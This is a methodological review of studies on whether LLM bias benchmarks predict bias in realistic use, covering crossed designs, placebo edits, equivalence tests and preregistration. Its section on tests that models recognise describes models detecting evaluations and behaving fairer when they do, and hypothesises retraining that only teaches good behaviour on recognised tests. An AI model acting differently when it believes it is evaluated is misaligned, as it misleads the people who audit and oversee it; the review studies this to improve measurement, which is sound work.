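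People ask chatbots for stories, advice and summaries, and few ask benchmark questions such as which of two strangers needed help with a ticket machine. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that tests with fixed answers can't capture the complexity of ordinary conversations. The contrast Guey and colleagues found between free writing and forced choice illustrates this concern.

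### Next-word tests and bedtime stories

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) makes the critics' case most directly. It starts with three standard scores for gender bias about occupations, all calculated from a model's next-word probabilities. Neutrality measures how far the model is from an even split between men and women for each occupation. Skew measures whether it leans toward one gender overall, and stereotype measures whether the gender it favours matches the occupation's stereotype.

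The researchers then calculated the same scores from longer texts of three kinds: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users (personas) and exercises for people learning English. They could run both versions on seven models (three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM). The table shows how closely the models' rankings on the standard scores matched their rankings on the longer texts.

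| Longer text | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

None of these correlations is significant, and their average is 0.12. In nine comparisons, the model that looked least biased on the standard test was never the least biased in the longer texts. Picking models at random would have produced one or two matches.

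Only the Llama 2 results bear directly on cross-benchmark consistency. All three standard scores ranked the 13-billion-parameter model as the least biased of the three sizes, but it came out best in only three of the nine realistic comparisons, exactly as many as chance would predict. The agreement between the scores therefore did not predict the results in the stories. However, the three scores came from one task, so this was closer to consistency within one benchmark than to agreement among three.

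Seven models are too few to show that the two kinds of test are unrelated. A rank correlation between seven models has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, and a study this size would detect a true correlation of 0.5 less than a fifth of the time. An observed value of 0.12 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.7 to 0.8. Averaging nine correlations narrows this range, but less than it would if each came from a different set of models. Even the complete lack of matches would happen about a quarter of the time if each of the nine comparisons were an independent one-in-seven guess.

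The results make a near-perfect relationship between standard test scores and bias in real use unlikely, and a developer would need something close to that to pick the best of several similar models. Lum and colleagues conclude only that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard tests as proxies for bias in real use, and a sample of seven models could not support a much stronger conclusion.

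Their rule for picking the winner is open to question, though. For skew and stereotype, they counted the most negative score as the least biased, so a model with a strong negative lean would rank as less biased than a model with no lean. A different rule might have produced more or fewer matches.

A separate analysis partly avoids the shortage of models by comparing the scores of 40 occupations within Llama 2. The researchers again found little relationship between the standard test and the longer texts, even after averaging the standard test scores over ten wordings.

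### Changing a model's answers on purpose

Model size and noise make correlations across models hard to interpret, as they did in the comparisons of benchmarks. A clearer test is to change one model's answers on one benchmark by a large, known amount and check whether its behaviour changes elsewhere. Because this compares the same model before and after the change, differences in size or original training can't explain the result.

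In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) studied three models that take spoken input (Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni and LTU-AS) and can therefore detect a speaker's gender from the voice alone. They trained small add-on sets of weights that made each model tend to select stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neutral answers on a multiple-choice benchmark.

They used two such benchmarks. Spoken StereoSet adapts StereoSet to speech, with 2,847 prompts about everyday life. SAGE, which the researchers created, is about occupations. In an invented example, a voice says "I've lost my keys", and the text explains that the speaker said this during a phone call between a pilot and a flight attendant. The model has to choose who lost the keys or answer that it can't tell. If the voice is a man's, "the pilot" is the stereotyped answer.

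The training worked almost perfectly on the benchmark it targeted. After being trained on Spoken StereoSet to give anti-stereotyped answers, Qwen2-Audio did so for 99% of new prompts with female voices and 100% with male voices, up from 43% and 50%. The next table shows how often the three models gave anti-stereotyped answers on SAGE before and after the same training.

| Model | Female voices, before | After | Male voices, before | After |
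|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 23% | 25% | 27% | 53% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 17% | 30% | 28% | 35% |
| LTU-AS | 37% | 30% | 47% | 28% |

Qwen2-Audio's answers changed a lot for male voices and hardly at all for female voices, while LTU-AS's answers shifted in the wrong direction for both. Stereotyped training carried over better in Qwen2-Audio, raising its share of stereotyped answers on SAGE from 68% to 87% for female voices and from 62% to 87% for male voices. But the same training lowered LLaMA-Omni's share of stereotyped answers to female voices from 70% to 57%.

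Some of this variation may be due to chance. Each percentage is based on 60 answers, which come from only 15 scenarios and apparently two voices. The two benchmarks also cover different stereotypes, and a model that has learned to reject stereotypes about who cooks dinner may not have learned to reject stereotypes about pilots.

Neutral training taught LLaMA-Omni to answer "can't tell" on SAGE. On Spoken StereoSet, which has no such option, the model then often invented a fourth answer, "None of the above". It seems to have learned to decline multiple-choice questions rather than to treat men and women alike.

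The researchers also gave the models four open-ended tasks: advising an unhappy worker, suggesting a career, deciding on a promotion and salary, and telling a bedtime story about the speaker. Another language model, which didn't know the speaker's gender, rated each response from 1 to 5 on three qualities, such as how strongly it endorsed the speaker as a leader. Anti-stereotyped training modestly shifted some qualities in the intended direction, had no clear effect on others and changed a few in unintended ways. Some of the trained models still suggested nursing to women who were interested in medicine, and administrative or leadership jobs to men.

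This part of the experiment could have missed moderate effects. Each task had one response for each of ten female and ten male voices. Comparing ten responses from before training with ten from afterwards can reliably detect only shifts of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is very large.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues show that a model's benchmark score can change almost completely while its other behaviour changes little. This is strong evidence against trusting an improvement when the developer has trained the model on similar questions. It is weaker evidence about models that nobody trained for the test, because an induced behaviour differs from one acquired in ordinary training. The benchmark may still be accurate for those models.

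### The same stereotypes in stories

The long-form tasks differed from the benchmarks in both subject and format. In *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025) kept the subject the same by turning BBQ into a writing task. They replaced the people in the second half of each BBQ text with "one" and "the other". In one story, a man and a woman leave graduate school, one to marry and adopt children and the other to work for an uncle. The model continues the story, and GPT-4 identifies from the continuation who did what.

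Each story has two versions that introduce the people in opposite orders. A pair of versions counts as neutral if the model never establishes who is who, or if it follows the order of introduction in both versions. The bias score is the difference between the numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped outcomes in the other pairs, divided by the total number of pairs.

All ten models leaned toward stereotypes, with scores from 0.10 to 0.18 in English and from 0.13 to 0.25 in Korean. But a model's bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions didn't help predict its score in the stories. The estimated slope between the two was 0.015 in English (p = 0.83) and −0.102 in Korean (p = 0.048). The Korean slope would mean that models with less bias on BBQ were slightly more biased in the Korean stories, but it is only just significant and comes from one of four such tests in the paper.

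Within a model family, more capable models tended to be less biased on BBQ but more biased in stories. In Korean stories, bias scores rose from 0.13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.21 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.25 for GPT-4o. One exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was less biased than Claude 3 Haiku in English stories. Training models to choose the neutral option may have lowered their BBQ bias scores without teaching them to avoid stereotypes when they write.

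The English results are too noisy to rule out a moderate relationship. The most and least biased models' scores were only 0.08 apart, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score varied by ±0.07 over five runs. GPT-4 may also have misread some passages. It answered 97% of the original BBQ questions correctly, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may make more mistakes with longer passages.

### Different applications

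Even a benchmark that predicted bias in stories might not predict bias in hiring decisions. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 12 datasets from nine areas of application, including medicine, law, recruitment and translation. It weighted results by how much harm a biased answer could do, so law counted three times as much as summarising news. No model was consistently fair, and the researchers conclude that bias doesn't transfer predictably from one application to another.

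Their published scores also make it possible to check how well BBQ predicts the other applications. The table gives the rank correlations for all eight models and then without the three small Llama models.

| Application | All eight models | Without the small Llamas |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Translation | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Film recommendations | 0.7 | 0.7 |
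| Stress in text messages | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Mental health posts | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Education | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Free writing | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Summarising news | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Court cases | −0.7 | −0.1 |

BBQ scores correlate strongly with fairness in recruitment and medicine, and negatively with fairness in court cases, almost entirely because of the gap between the small Llama models and the rest. The small models did worst on BBQ and recruitment, but had the best fairness scores on court cases. Their F1 scores on court cases were only 12% to 25%, compared with 46% to 60% for the commercial models. A model that gets most cases wrong for every group has little room to do worse for one of them, so the Llamas' high fairness scores may reflect their low accuracy. Without the small Llamas, only five models remain, and the correlations in the last column are too uncertain to show much.

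Refusals affect the scores too. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts in the text-message dataset, and the researchers scored these refusals as unfairness. They argue this is partly justified because the model tended to refuse when a prompt mentioned a minor or a teenager. Another team might have discarded the refusals and ranked the model much higher.

### Associations and decisions

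A model can associate a group with low status and still treat its members equally. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite family. In the association test, eight models received only a surname and had to divide 100 probability points among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. In the decision test, the models scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant's evidence stayed the same while the surname changed.

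Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common surnames. The difference was 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 54 for Claude Sonnet 5. Elite surnames also scored higher than rare ones in all eight models, so the unusualness of the names doesn't fully explain the difference. Yet in the decision test, equivalence tests showed that any effect of an elite surname was smaller than 0.1 standard deviations for five models, including Gemini and Claude. The other three results were too imprecise or too close to this limit to show the same.

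Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). This is weak evidence by itself, because true values from about −0.6 to 0.8 are compatible with it. The equivalence tests are much better evidence. A team could have run several association tests like this one, found significant status bias on all of them, and still been wrong to expect the same bias in these decisions.

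However, the surnames had little chance to affect the decisions. Every applicant came with four kinds of relevant evidence, and the instructions in the main test stated how much weight to give each. This resembles a disambiguated BBQ question more than an ambiguous one. A variant without explicit weights also showed no significant advantage for elite names, but it still supplied the evidence. X had planned to repeat the test in English, with repeated runs and with a different provider, but cancelled these checks because spending had reached $7.10, over a preset limit of $6.75.

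### Evidence that bias carries over

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured how much more often each of four models linked an occupation to "he" than to "she" in WinoBias sentences, once using next-word probabilities and once using multiple-choice prompts, some with worked examples. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 in every model. On a shortened version of BBQ, the lower bound was 0.98 for age but only 0.42 for nationality.

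This is good evidence that a model's stereotypes persist when the task changes from next-word prediction to answering questions. But the tests of the two tasks use the same sentences and the same scoring rule. Sivakumar and colleagues chose a common rule because they suspected that earlier studies had found no relationship only because they measured each task differently. The common rule solves that problem, but because the sentences are also shared, an oddity in the WinoBias sentences would affect both results. Answering multiple-choice questions about these sentences is also very different from ordinary uses such as writing bedtime stories.

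The correlation also compares occupations within a model, whereas a developer usually wants to compare models. Suppose two tests measure how strongly two models link surgeons to men and nurses to women:

| | Surgeon, test 1 | Nurse, test 1 | Surgeon, test 2 | Nurse, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Model B | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Within each model, the tests agree perfectly about which occupation leans toward men. But on test 1, model A is twice as biased as model B, and on test 2 it is less than half as biased. The amount of bias can also differ between tests when the correlation across occupations is high. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, average bias was 22% when measured with next-word probabilities and 10% with direct questions, although the correlation was above 0.9.

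In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) offer better evidence for artificial tests because they tested the same names in both real and artificial text. They measured how a model's judgment of a text changed when they swapped the politician, party, company or news source named in it. The real texts were news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements, and GPT-5.1 wrote the artificial ones. Scores for the same names on the two kinds of text had correlations of 0.74 to 0.98.

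Artificial wording therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a test. But the model did the same task with the same labels on artificial and real text, and GPT-5.1 rewrote some of the real sentences to remove clues about who they described. Elbouanani and colleagues tested only classification and warn against extending their results to free writing. Like the WinoBias study, their study compares cases within a model and doesn't show which model is fairest.

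These results fit with the weaker ones if bias carries over best between similar tasks. The correlations were high when the model answered similar questions or classified different texts, and mostly low or inconsistent when the task changed from choosing an answer to writing a story. The occupation analysis of Llama 2 supports this explanation. Like the WinoBias study, it compared occupations within a model, but it found little relationship when the task changed. But the two studies used different models and scores, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

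### Problems with realistic tests

Defenders of standard benchmarks can reply that realistic tests also predict one another poorly. When Lum and colleagues compared their three kinds of longer text, the average correlations were only 0.04 for stories and personas, 0.06 for stories and English exercises, and 0.18 for personas and exercises. The objection that a next-word test doesn't predict results on bedtime stories therefore also applies to using bedtime stories to predict results on personas. The researchers accept this and recommend a separate test for each use, but people use chatbots for thousands of purposes, too many to test them all.

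Realistic tests have artefacts too. Their scores often depend on another language model's judgment, and their prompts still come from researchers. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use the varied prompts of real users or measure any effect on people. Longer texts also cost more to produce, so samples are often small. Lum and colleagues collected 30 texts of each kind per occupation from each Llama 2 model. With 30 texts, even a model that chose each character's gender at random, with equal probability, would get an average neutrality score of about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is perfectly even and 1 is always the same gender.

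A fair answer can also be harder to define in ordinary use. On an ambiguous BBQ question, naming the pensioner is wrong because the text doesn't support it. But when a model writes stories about surgeons, a single story about a man isn't wrong, and people can disagree about whether a hundred stories should match the share of men among real surgeons or be half about women.

Tang and colleagues combine the two approaches, using 8 million generated conversations about benchmark questions. But both speakers in every conversation were language models, so the study can't show whether the same thing happens with human users.

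### What each side could accept as proof

Critics could accept a set of agreeing benchmarks if it picked less biased models for some real use more often than chance, on models that its designers hadn't already tested. This would take more models than any of these studies used. The approximate number a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *ρ* is

$$n \approx 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2$$

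which gives 29 models for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Desai and colleagues ranked 53 models, so the first number is within reach. The models would have to be reasonably independent, not 29 versions of Llama.

Defenders of the consistency requirement would have to qualify their position if several reliable benchmarks agreed that retraining had reduced bias, but several reliable tests of ordinary use found that it hadn't. They could reasonably reject a realistic test that had never been shown to detect bias, for example by finding a planted disparity. They could also point out that a benchmark may correctly indicate whether bias is present even if it can't rank models. In the study by Jin and colleagues, all ten models leaned toward stereotypes in their stories, even though BBQ scores couldn't predict which would lean the most.

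None of these studies compared findings that hold on several benchmarks with findings that hold on only one. To do so, researchers could test many retraining methods on three benchmarks and measure which of the apparent improvements also appear in users' own tasks. If improvements found on all three benchmarks were no more likely to appear in those tasks than improvements found on only one, requiring agreement would not improve predictions of behaviour in ordinary use.

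## Study designs that separate a real effect from a shared artefact

A team that only wants to know whether its three agreeing benchmarks share an artefact can change the suspected feature and see whether the result changes too. This would be faster and cheaper than checking many retraining methods against users' own tasks.

### Varying content, format and scoring separately

When BBQ and CrowS-Pairs disagree, the cause could be their items, answer formats or scoring rules. In a crossed design, every set of items appears in every format and, ideally, under every scoring rule.

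Suppose a team retrains a model to reduce gender stereotyping. The team tests it with one set of questions about work and another about family life, each asked with and without a neutral option. The table shows the change in bias score, with negative numbers meaning less stereotyping.

| | With neutral option | Without neutral option |
|---|---|---|
| Work questions | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Family questions | −0.18 | 0.00 |

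If the team had run only the two benchmarks in the first column, it would have reported a consistent reduction in bias. The second column suggests that the model mostly learned to decline. For content *c* and format *f*, the change is

$$\Delta_{cf} = \mu + C_c + F_f + I_{cf}$$

Here *μ* is the average change (−0.10), *C* is the contribution of the content (±0.01) and *F* is the contribution of the format (±0.09). *I* is the interaction, which measures whether the format mattered more for one set of questions than for the other, and is zero in this example.

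Four separate p-values can't provide these estimates or show that the columns differ. The crossed design tests the difference directly. With independent items, though, the difference between two formats has twice the standard error of the average change, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many items.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, used a crossed design on five benchmarks of harmful answers. They gave 13 models the prompts from all five and scored every answer with all five scoring methods. Changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate more (median standard deviation 0.155) than changing the prompts did (0.099), although the evidence for this difference was borderline (p = 0.05).

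One scoring method rated 97% of the answers to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while the other four rated between 12% and 45% of the same answers that way. The first method also gave rates near 100% on the other benchmarks' prompts, so a team that used only that method would have concluded from all five benchmarks that every model was dangerous. The check took fairly little work because the researchers generated each answer once and reused it for all five methods.

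### Factors within one benchmark

The same approach works inside a single benchmark. In *Better Bias Benchmarking of Language Models via Multi-factor Analysis*, Powers, Baldini and colleagues (2025) group the variables into domain factors (what the question is about), prompt factors (how it is asked) and model factors (which model answers, and with what settings). They first check which combinations the benchmark covers. Then they estimate how the factors and their interactions contribute to bias, and look for subgroups of questions where bias is concentrated.

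They demonstrate this on *SocialStigmaQA*, a set of about 10,000 prompts by Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues (2023) that covers 93 stigmas in the United States. A model might, for example, be biased against former prisoners only in one style of prompt. Testing stigmas and prompt styles separately could miss this bias, because each test would average over the other factor.

An analysis can also credit an effect to the wrong factor. In *Statistical Bias in Bias Benchmark Design*, Powers and colleagues list eight factors in BBQ's questions about race, including gender, which the original analysis left out. More than half of the nearly 2,000 prompts about African Americans have male subjects. A model biased against men in these situations could therefore appear biased against Black people, and a second benchmark with mostly male subjects would seem to confirm it. Powers and colleagues show only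 that the original analysis couldn't rule this out, not that it happened.

### Comparing a demographic change with an irrelevant one

Changing "he" to "she" changes the text as well as the gender, and language models often react to trivial changes in text. A placebo comparison measures how much they react to a change that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate for gender swaps.

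The placebo rewording has to change about as much of the text as the demographic edit does. In a test with a small Llama model, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14% as the rewording grew from 5% of the tokens to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched the two in size. When they applied this method to Discrim-Eval, the raw effects in two Llama models reached 1.00 log-odds, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from the matched rewording. This doesn't contradict the findings of Tamkin and colleagues, who tested a different model, Claude 2.0. With only 70 decisions, the test may also have missed real effects.

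Yang and colleagues also checked that their method could detect an obvious effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, and the two Llama models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time.

The direction of changed answers matters as well as their number. Suppose a model makes 1,000 hiring decisions. Rewording the applications changes 141 of them, about half in each direction. Switching the applicants from men to women changes 149, all from "yes" to "no". The rates are nearly the same, but the second result is serious discrimination.

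A signed test, which measures the direction of a shift, can detect a bias that a count of changed answers may miss. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a clearly significant bias, but changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did.

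### Rating and ranking applicants

Placebos can also help settle a dispute about format. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models allocate charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated each claimant separately, but penalised some groups when they ranked claimants side by side. If this reversal is general, two audits of the same model could contradict each other just because they use different formats.

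Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each domain, they took 12 applications from AgentFairBench and submitted each one under 40 different names that signal race and gender. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

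The ranking test had four versions:

| | Identical applications | Applications of varying quality |
|---|---|---|
| Names suggest different races | Transparent test | Disguised test |
| Names suggest the same race and gender | Only a hobby or neighbourhood differs | Placebo |

In the disguised test, each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The placebo used the same arrangement with meaningless groups, to measure how often the design produces a false positive.

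The reversal did not appear. In the main test, which they fixed in advance, the researchers checked whether Black job applicants did better when rated than when ranked. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of the 36 planned contrasts, which covered Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants across three domains and three formats, was significant after correction for multiple tests.

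Some of the effects may still be real. Models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half of the 0.090 that Lukk found. Both intervals exclude zero before correction for multiple tests. The lending result's p-value of about 0.0025 would be convincing if it were the only test, but with 36 tests a single result needs a p-value below about 0.0014. In triage the difference was only 0.003. A small rating advantage for Black applicants therefore seems plausible in hiring and lending, but it doesn't meet the requirement of consistency across the three domains.

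The study also shows why every name should appear on every application. In an extra test of reworded instructions, the schedule accidentally gave Black names weaker applications, with an average baseline rating of 2.96 compared with 3.39 for white names. One rewording then seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

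### Planted disparities and equivalence tests

To check that their study could have detected an effect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis:

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

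The analysis reliably found the two larger disparities, but the disputed effects are closer in size to the smaller ones. A disparity added to the rankings also can't show whether the models noticed the race that a name suggests. Planting it in the model would test more of the process, as Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues did by training models to give stereotyped answers. (Guey and colleagues used a rougher check when they added weaker models that they expected their benchmarks to separate.)

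In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin Δ, the size of effect worth excluding, and concludes that the true effect is smaller if

$$|\text{estimate}| + 1.645 \times SE < \Delta$$

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −Δ and +Δ. Vohra and Ravikiran set Δ to the effect sizes Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. For ranking in hiring, the estimate was 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027, so the left side is 0.052, which is below 0.067, and the test succeeds. The rating results also exclude an effect of the published size in all three domains.

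The ranking results for lending and triage can't rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's, because the smallest effects the study could reliably detect there were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, two to three times the margin. Even the hiring result needs some caution. The first sample was too small to exclude the published effect, and the researchers disclose that they collected another 12,000 rankings of individual applicants after seeing its results. The test also covers only Black applicants, whereas Lukk's figure of 0.067 was for Asian claimants.

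When the researchers ran Lukk's original charity materials on their five models, both effects were in the published direction, but neither was significant. The researchers suggest that something about those materials may cause the reversal. Their decision to allow ties could also matter, because a model that has to rank identical applicants may favour some of them in ways it wouldn't if ties were allowed.

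An effect can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports this result for one scaffold (software that organises how a model works through a task). The equivalence margin was two percentage points, the smallest difference its researchers thought could affect a decision to deploy a model. The scaffold's overall effect was significant but within that margin. On BBQ, it changed the score by 0.21 points, whereas two other scaffolds lowered it by 7.6 and 8.3 points.

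The acceptable margin depends on the application, which is why El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, do not set one for BBQ. That is reasonable for a general study, but a team making a specific claim can state what size of effect would matter to it. It should do so before seeing the results, because almost any null result passes if the margin is wide enough.

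### Position effects

Vohra and Ravikiran found that applicants gained 0.11 rank positions when they were presented to the model first (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). This was a gain of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the ranking tests. The confidence interval for the difference between these effects was −0.167 to 0.057, so the study can't establish that position matters more than race or gender. But it does show that the order of applicants can affect a ranking about as much as the demographic differences an audit is designed to detect.

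The order in which applicants are listed could easily become a shared artefact. Suppose three hiring benchmarks all list the white applicant first. A model that favours the first applicant listed, but has no racial preference, would then appear to favour white applicants on all three. Rotating the order removes the problem and lets the researcher measure the position effect.

### Tests that models recognise

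A model that recognises bias tests could look fair on every benchmark without being fair elsewhere. Suppose a model's lean toward stereotypes is 0.30 in ordinary use but zero when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the questions on each of three benchmarks, it will score 0.15 on all three. If retraining then makes it recognise 95% of them, the scores will fall to 0.015. Retraining will appear to have removed 90% of the bias on all three benchmarks, even though the model is just as biased in ordinary use.

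Models recognise the most obvious tests. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked what it was for. When choosing from a list of possible purposes, the models identified the transparent ranking test as a fairness test every time. When answering in their own words, they identified it 89% of the time, but identified the disguised version only 2% of the time.

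When given a list of purposes to choose from, the models labelled 70% of the disguised tests as fairness tests, but they did the same for 74% of the placebos, which contained no demographic contrast. The option "a test of fairness or demographic bias" seems to have prompted the answer. Without the placebos, the researchers might have concluded that their disguise had failed.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Lukk's study, models mostly split the money equally when the claimants differed only in name, and bias was several times greater in disguised audits. In Vohra and Ravikiran's transparent ranking test, the models always ranked the four applicants equally. But they also did this when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they usually described those as fairness tests too. The models may have tied the applicants because they recognised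 a test or because the applications were almost identical. The study can't separate these explanations, since the two features always occurred together.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change whether it recognises the test without changing the test's content. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' own values influence their answers, added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the measured bias in almost every model. That bias concerned the models' values rather than demographic groups, but fairness researchers could use the same method.

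Models can also respond to the style of a test without recognising it as one. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, varied whether a prompt contained test-like instructions and whether it mentioned gender. With test-like framing, six open models became more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models knew they were in a test, since the prompt's style alone could produce the change. In either case, benchmarks that share test-like framing could agree because of that framing.

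A team can use a tool such as *EvalDetectBench*, by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), to measure how easily models recognise its benchmarks as tests. The result depends on the prompt, because one that reveals recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

### Choosing benchmarks in advance

None of these controls helps if a team runs ten benchmarks and reports only the three that agree, and such a study does not meet the consistency requirement. Suppose there is no real effect, but each benchmark has the 10.25% chance of a misleading result calculated earlier for separate artefacts. Three benchmarks chosen in advance would all give misleading results in the same direction in about one in 930 studies, while at least three out of ten would do so in about one in 13.

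*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes selective reporting in research on algorithms that classify people. It distinguishes searching through many groups for a convenient result from searching through many fairness metrics. In a medical dataset, four of 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people, so someone who reported only one metric could have argued for either conclusion.

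They also point out that researchers usually want significant results, whereas a company may prefer a nonsignificant one that makes its product look fair. A company could therefore choose short or saturated benchmarks on which hardly any model shows bias.

Selecting which datasets to report can make even a worthless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately worthless idea that beat a standard method on all twenty datasets reported, because the researchers had picked those twenty. Readers usually can't detect such selection because, as *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) notes, a published study gives them no way to check when its authors made their choices.

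Preregistration solves much of this problem. Before collecting data, the team publishes a dated plan that names the benchmarks, the scoring rules, the expected direction of the effect and the main test. The team can still run other analyses, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, but reports them separately. A team that has already run ten benchmarks can report all ten and use a partial conjunction test to establish how many show the effect.

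Another option is a multiverse analysis, which repeats the evaluation with every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) used this method to show that evaluation choices alone can give the same model very different fairness scores. However, neither preregistration nor a multiverse analysis removes a shared artefact; for example, a team can preregister three benchmarks that all have the same fault.

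### A plan for testing one claim

Suppose a developer claims that retraining a chatbot on edited conversations reduces gender bias. Before retraining, the model's lean toward gender stereotypes is about 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. The developer decides that a reduction of less than 0.05 would be too small to matter and preregisters five tests:

| Test | What it varies | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
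| BBQ questions about gender | Nothing (starting point) | The result is due to chance |
| The same questions without the neutral option | Answer format | The model only declines more often |
| The same stories as a writing task, as in the study by Jin and colleagues | Format and scoring | The change affects only multiple-choice answers |
| WinoBias | Content and task | The result comes from BBQ's stories |
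| New job applications of varying quality, with men's and women's names | Content and how recognisable the test is | The model behaves well only on obvious tests |

On every test, a positive score means the model follows stereotypes. For the job applications, this means favouring men for jobs like engineering and women for jobs like nursing. Human raters check a sample of the scores on the writing task without knowing which model wrote each story.

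The plan also needs several controls:

- A second copy of the model gets the same amount of retraining on conversations unrelated to gender. The effect is the difference between the two copies, so changes that any retraining would cause cancel out.
- The developer repeats both kinds of retraining several times, because a single pair of models can't show how much the results vary between runs.
- A third copy, trained to follow stereotypes slightly more often, provides a planted disparity that each test should detect.
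- Placebo versions change a name to another of the same gender or reword a sentence.
- The order of people and answer options rotates.
- Disambiguated BBQ questions check that the model still answers when the text contains the answer.
- An open-ended question in a separate session measures how often each model recognises the tests.

For each test, the developer reports the reduction in bias with its confidence interval, the bias score before and after, the share of neutral or missing answers, and the lean among the remaining answers. The developer also reports the difference between the first two tests, which is the effect of the neutral option. The scores before and after are needed because a fall from 0.20 to −0.20 is a large change but doesn't make the model less biased.

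Enough data to refute the claim means enough to show that a true effect of zero is smaller than 0.05. If the difference between the two copies has a standard deviation of 0.6 per item, an 80% chance of showing this takes

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.84) \times 0.6}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 890$$

independent items per test, before allowing for variation between training runs. BBQ has too few templates for this, so the developer would probably have to write many more about gender.

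The claim passes if the reduction is significant and at least 0.05 on all five tests, without creating a comparable disparity in the opposite direction. It fails as a general claim if, on any test that detected the planted disparity, the 90% confidence interval for the reduction lies entirely below 0.05. If an interval includes both zero and 0.05, that test is inconclusive and needs more items.

The developer could also learn from which tests showed no improvement. If bias fell on the original BBQ questions but not on the same questions without a neutral option, the developer could claim only that the model more often declines to guess. If bias fell on the first four tests but not in the job applications, the developer should repeat the applications with a note saying that they are a fairness test. If bias fell only with the note, that would suggest that the retraining had taught the model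 to behave well when it recognises a test.
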